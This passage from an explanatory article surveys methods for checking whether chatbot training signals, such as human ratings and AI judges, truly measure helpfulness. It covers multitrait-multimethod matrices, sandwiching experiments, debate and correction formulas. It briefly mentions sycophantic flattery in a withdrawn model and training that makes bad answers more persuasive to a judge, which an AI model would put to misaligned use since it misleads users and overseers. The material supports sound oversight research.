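| It still does so after training | Fresh ratings of the trained chatbot's answers | Accuracy that falls as training goes on |
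| Raters prefer answers because they are helpful | Choices that change when an edit makes an answer less helpful | Choices that change when only the tone does |
| Answers that raters find helpful do help users | More users finish their task after highly rated answers | Users are satisfied but still stuck |
| Training on the reward leaves users better off | A trial comparing the chatbot before and after training | Higher ratings with worse results for users |

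Raters' choices are observable, so a developer can settle claims about predicting them by counting how many predictions were correct. Claims about helpfulness itself depend on the later inferences.

Writing the argument mostly takes staff time, including time from people outside the engineering team. Its weakness is that a team will test only the rival explanations it thinks of. OpenAI's guidelines already named sycophancy, so a written argument for the thumbs-up signal would probably have listed flattery. It would have been much less likely to list sustainability. Movva and colleagues had to search without a prior list to find that raters penalised it. Judging the evidence is also subjective. Salaudeen and colleagues grade the support for each claim about GPQA as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and acknowledge that another reader might grade it differently.

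### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put part of this argument in numerical form. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulates all the correlations. The table below is an example with invented numbers, in which the traits are an answer's helpfulness and apparent length, and the methods are ratings by people and by an AI judge. Reliabilities are in brackets.

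| | People, helpfulness | People, length | Judge, helpfulness | Judge, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, helpfulness | (0.75) | | | |
| People, length | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge, helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.60 | (0.95) | |
| Judge, length | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.70 | (0.97) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, lists rules for reading it, including the rule that two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method. The judge fails this test because its helpfulness scores correlate at 0.45 with people's helpfulness ratings but at 0.70 with its own length scores. Its helpfulness scores also correlate more strongly with people's length ratings (0.60) than with their helpfulness ratings. A developer who had calculated only the 0.45 correlation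 might have called the judge moderately valid.

Failing the check does not make the judge useless. Holding the judge's length score constant, the two helpfulness measures still correlate at 0.32.

Real ratings can fail much worse. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* examines 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers' ratings of different qualities correlated with one another at 0.54 on average, but their ratings of any one quality correlated with the experts' ratings of it at no more than 0.07.

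The matrix cannot show which panel was right, but the paper also measured what made the ratings vary. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore useless for ranking the systems, although they did vary with the article being summarised. The panels also followed different procedures. The experts saw one another's scores before their second round, so some of their agreement may not have been independent.

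A high correlation between two traits can reflect a real relationship, since good answers may really be longer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between length and human quality scores in one set of summaries. Correcting an AI judge for length on those summaries lowered its success rate at picking the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. Such comparisons also depend on how researchers process the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo, the tendency to rate every quality of an essay alike, after allowing for the essay's overall quality. The same human raters had halo values of 0.00–0.26 when analysed alone and 0.36–0.59 when analysed together with AI judges.

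The matrix takes little extra work if people and a judge are already rating the same answers, but the methods must be different enough that they are unlikely to share the same errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a matrix from two personality questionnaires that language models had filled in. Both rely on a model's description of itself, so agreement between them is weak evidence about its behaviour. The paper therefore also compared the questionnaire scores with people's ratings of what the models did, and treated this comparison as the main test. In the helpfulness example, people and the judge may both reward a confident tone. Their helpfulness scores would then correlate strongly, and nobody would notice the shared bias unless the matrix included tone as a trait.

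### Sandwiching

A developer can also obtain a better measurement for a small sample and compare the signal with it. Cotra proposed one such design, called sandwiching, in 2021. It uses a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, without consulting experts, and the experts then grade the result. If a labelling method works on tasks that experts can check, developers have some reason to trust it on tasks that nobody can check.

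In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes, and a different 100 without it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. Another answered questions about long stories from QuALITY, with five minutes for each question.

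| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the chatbot did better than either alone, but even their combined votes fell well short of the expert estimates. The combined votes were also overconfident. At the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

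The experiment departed from the design in several ways. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. A developer labelling uncertain answers would not have that feedback. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best of the five participants in each of the two groups, because both outperformed the model without help. This kept the model "sandwiched" but left four people per task.

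*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) applied the idea to training labels. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles were right, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the known answers. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic improved the verdicts compared with letting the stronger model defend its own answer, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic to summarise. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they had the known answers, and they leave open whether the pattern would hold for work such as essays.

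Sandwiching also requires experts who can settle the question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts may disagree about how much evidence an experiment on one model provides about whether another is deceiving its developers. Breaking such a question into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier to judge.

### How many reference labels are enough

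Good reference judgments take a lot of labor to collect. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "gold" for assessments by someone who knows the subject and actually needed the information. It cites one search-engine evaluation that took six contractors two to four weeks and typically covered only a few tens of queries. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, each condition had a separate group of raters, with about 80 people and 185 hours of rating per group.

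Developers therefore tend to check small samples, which can reveal only large faults. The table assumes a random sample, a perfect reference and 95% confidence.

| Labels checked | Margin of error if 80% are right | Highest error rate that could still produce no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points | 26% |
| 50 | ±11 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.3% |

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compared ten verdicts from each of three AI judges with a human annotator's. Two of the judges matched the annotator in every case the annotator could decide. The paper rightly treats this check as a way to detect a badly miscalibrated judge, not to estimate a judge's error rate. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) collected 50 expert judgements on ten pairs of research reports. Its AI judge agreed with the experts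 68% of the time (confidence interval 54% to 80%). That interval includes the 58% rate at which the experts agreed with one another, so the data cannot show whether the judge matched an expert or did better. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of debate carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their p-value for that rise is 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of an effect.

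A small reference sample can correct a larger set of cheap labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates an AI judge's error rates from human labels and uses them to adjust its average. The standard adjustment uses the judge's sensitivity (here the share of good answers it approves) and its specificity (the share of bad answers it rejects):

true share of good answers = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

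If a judge approves 70% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the corrected estimate of the share of good answers is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. In some conditions this correction gives a more precise estimate than spending the whole budget on human labels. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, even the best correction cannot cut the number of reference labels by more than half. The adjustment also corrects only the average, so a chatbot trained on the judge's individual verdicts would still earn rewards for the bad answers the judge approved.

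### Following users afterwards

If a training signal is meant to measure whether people are helped, a developer can check it against what happens to them. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for educational software. Researchers would first test whether labels such as "good hint" predict later learning. They would then run a trial to see whether students learn more from a tutor trained on those labels than from a reasonable alternative.

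Such trials need many people. If half of all students pass a test with the ordinary tutor, a trial needs about 385 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, and about 9,800 for the same chance of detecting a rise to 52%. Outcomes also take time to appear, and a company may have released several new models by then. The results can miss harms that nobody recorded, just as a test score doesn't show whether a student came to rely on the tutor.

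Asking users how well a product worked is cheaper, but *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. However, the paper scored performance with an AI judge, which also needs checking. The judge's scores correlated with the consensus of three human raters at 0.58 for image generation but at only 0.17 and 0.16 for the other two tasks.

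### Predicting a label without the intended quantity

One audit is to train a second model to predict the existing labels from features unrelated to quality, such as length or formatting. If the model can predict them, the labels may not measure quality. The audit requires no new labels. Chen and colleagues ran a simple version on the labels used to validate AI judges.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger one in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes a joke received, and set up 42 prediction tasks. For each task they compared three predictors. The first used only computer programs, which might count words or run tests. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to the text. The third was a model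 trained on the full text as well.

In software, mathematics, law and journalism, programs and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the preference that the full model could predict. Peer review and creative writing had the largest remainders. What remains might be a shared taste that people cannot put into words, or it might be a shortcut that the criteria missed. Spangher and colleagues therefore tested each feature for signs that it was spurious:

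- Does it carry information from outside the text, such as the time of posting?
- Does it predict the label only through something else? First-person writing, for example, might do well because it is common in a popular genre.
- Does a language model reviewing the feature consider it irrelevant to quality?

They also estimated how much they had failed to find, borrowing a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If most proposals in the latest round of searching are repeats, few are probably left. In its simplest form, the limit on the missing predictive value is:

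G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement from the latest round, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the round improved accuracy by 0.4 points and 20% of its proposals were new, the missing features should add at most 0.1 points. The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable features first, so Spangher and colleagues add an allowance for rare but important features.

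An audit of this kind shows which features predict a label, but not whether they should. Suppose that length alone identifies the preferred answer 64% of the time and the full text 70%. Length then accounts for 14 of the 20 points above chance, either because raters like long answers or because helpful answers tend to be longer. Changing an answer's length while keeping its content fixed would help to distinguish these explanations. The labels may also be poor proxies. For example, a paper's citations depend on more than its quality, so even a perfect prediction of citations would be an imperfect measure of quality.

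Spangher and colleagues also found that the more weight a preference model gave to written criteria, the more it lost of the preferences those criteria did not capture. The reverse did not happen. A developer who replaces raters with a rubric after a failed audit may therefore remove some real judgement as well as a shortcut.

### Learning from disagreement

Low agreement among raters can also help developers find a badly defined concept, but only if they look at where the raters disagree. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues criticise education researchers for treating a kappa above some threshold, such as 0.8, as proof of good labels. One expert may label a tutor's hint as effective support and another as giving away the answer. If they discuss it until they agree, the final dataset will not show that they disagreed, and the definition of a good hint will be no clearer.

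They suggest asking raters to explain such cases and then revising the definition, or keeping both labels if both readings are reasonable. Sometimes the problem is the agreement statistic. Two people coding a video of a maths lesson may notice the same error, but one marks it when the student says "17u" and the other when the software rejects it. Kappa counts these as disagreements. They cite a study of classroom video in which raw agreement often exceeded 90% while kappa was low.

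This check takes raters' time and delays the project, since a new definition means labelling items again. It also can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If a team defines student engagement as raising a hand, raters will agree almost perfectly, but a model trained on their labels will miss students who are quietly absorbed in their work.

### Repeating the checks during training

All these checks describe the outputs that somebody examined, and training changes the outputs. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, a lecture for economists, warn that a measure validated as a description can stop being valid once people base decisions on it, because others change their behaviour in response. A chatbot in training changes its behaviour far more quickly than people do.

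In the earlier example, an AI judge approved 70% of answers, and the correction put the true share of good ones at 60%. Suppose that training makes bad answers more persuasive, so the judge rejects 40% of them instead of 60%, while the share of good answers stays the same. The judge will then approve 78% of answers. A developer who still uses the old error rates will calculate that 76% are good and report an improvement of 16 percentage points, although the true share is still 60%. The developer would need new reference labels on the new answers to discover the mistake.

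Changing the judge also calls for a new check. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and compared successive versions of AI judges. Only one of the upgrades they tested between neighbouring versions clearly improved the judge, and that was from a very small model to a slightly larger one. A company that upgrades its judge partway through a project can't assume that scores from before and after are comparable.

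The reference must also stay out of training. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues describe a 2024 search competition in which one team, knowing which AI judge the organisers might use, sorted its results by that judge's own scores and did well. The same thing can happen by accident when a developer uses a reference to choose between versions. If 50 versions of a chatbot each answer 80% of questions correctly on average, and each is tested on its own 200 questions, the best will score about 86% by luck alone. The developer should retest the chosen version on questions that weren't used to choose it.

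Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, recommend evaluating the accuracy of feedback separately from the ability of the model trained on it. They expect this to matter more as models learn from other models' scores, with less independent evidence to support them.

### Whether every reference needs a reference

One objection to these proposals is that expert answers, diagnoses and user outcomes are themselves measures and could be wrong. If a signal needs a validated reference, the reference would seem to need one too, and so on without end. Wallach and colleagues note that labels in common use may never have been validated. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues add that when two evaluations disagree, nobody can conclude that either is wrong without knowing something about the validity of each.

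Dell and Rambachan accept that "validation cannot recurse forever", so they ask only that researchers explain how they built each reference and include at least some well-accepted measures that rely on a different method. Researchers can then state what a good measure must do, for example correlate at 0.3 or more with task completion and at no more than 0.4 with length. They keep every candidate that meets the conditions and report the range of conclusions these candidates give. If three rewards meet the conditions and give estimates of 2, 5 and 9 points for a chatbot's improvement, the researchers should report a range of 2 to 9 points.

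Imperfect measures can correct one another if their faults differ. Suppose researchers have raters' scores, experts' scores and a record of how far users got with their task. Each reflects helpfulness plus some fault of its own, and the faults are unrelated. If raters and experts correlate at 0.42, raters and outcomes at 0.30, and experts and outcomes at 0.35, the raters' correlation with helpfulness is:

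√(0.42 × 0.30 / 0.35) = 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.70 for the experts and 0.50 for the outcomes, although nobody has measured helpfulness directly. The hospital study used similar reasoning, without the formula, when it supported diagnoses with blood tests.

The calculation goes wrong if two of the measures share a fault. If raters and experts both like a confident tone, their correlation might rise to 0.56 with everything else unchanged. The formula then gives 0.69 for the raters, 0.81 for the experts and only 0.43 for the outcomes, so the one measure unaffected by tone looks the worst. Researchers cannot detect this error from three correlations alone, but adding a fourth measure with a different fault could reveal it, because the raters' figure would be 0.69 when calculated from one set of three measures and 0.60 from another.

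Sometimes the reference used to test a signal partly depends on that signal. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI judge for teaching videos against reference scores that a researcher had settled after reading the judge's comments. The study therefore also compared the judge with the average score from 12 experts who had rated the videos without seeing its output.

The objection still applies when people disagree about what the quantity is. If some users want comfort and others want information, adding more measures will not settle which of the two is helpfulness, so the developer has to choose.

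### Checks that developers are known to use

Public accounts of commercial practice mostly describe comparisons with a reference and trials with users. OpenAI had engineers review benchmark tests, and after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o it added a test for sycophancy. The Qwen Team screened its training tasks and monitored how its model passed them. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm compared its scores with patients' chronic conditions, but only after outside researchers had done so. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, say that commercial systems use AI judges to assess search results at scale.

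Bowman and colleagues' experiment shows that Anthropic has tried sandwiching in research, but it does not show that the company checks its production labels this way. No developer seems to have published a Campbell and Fiske matrix or a full validity argument for a reward it trains on. Companies may well run more checks than they disclose, and they have little reason to publicise the ones that fail.
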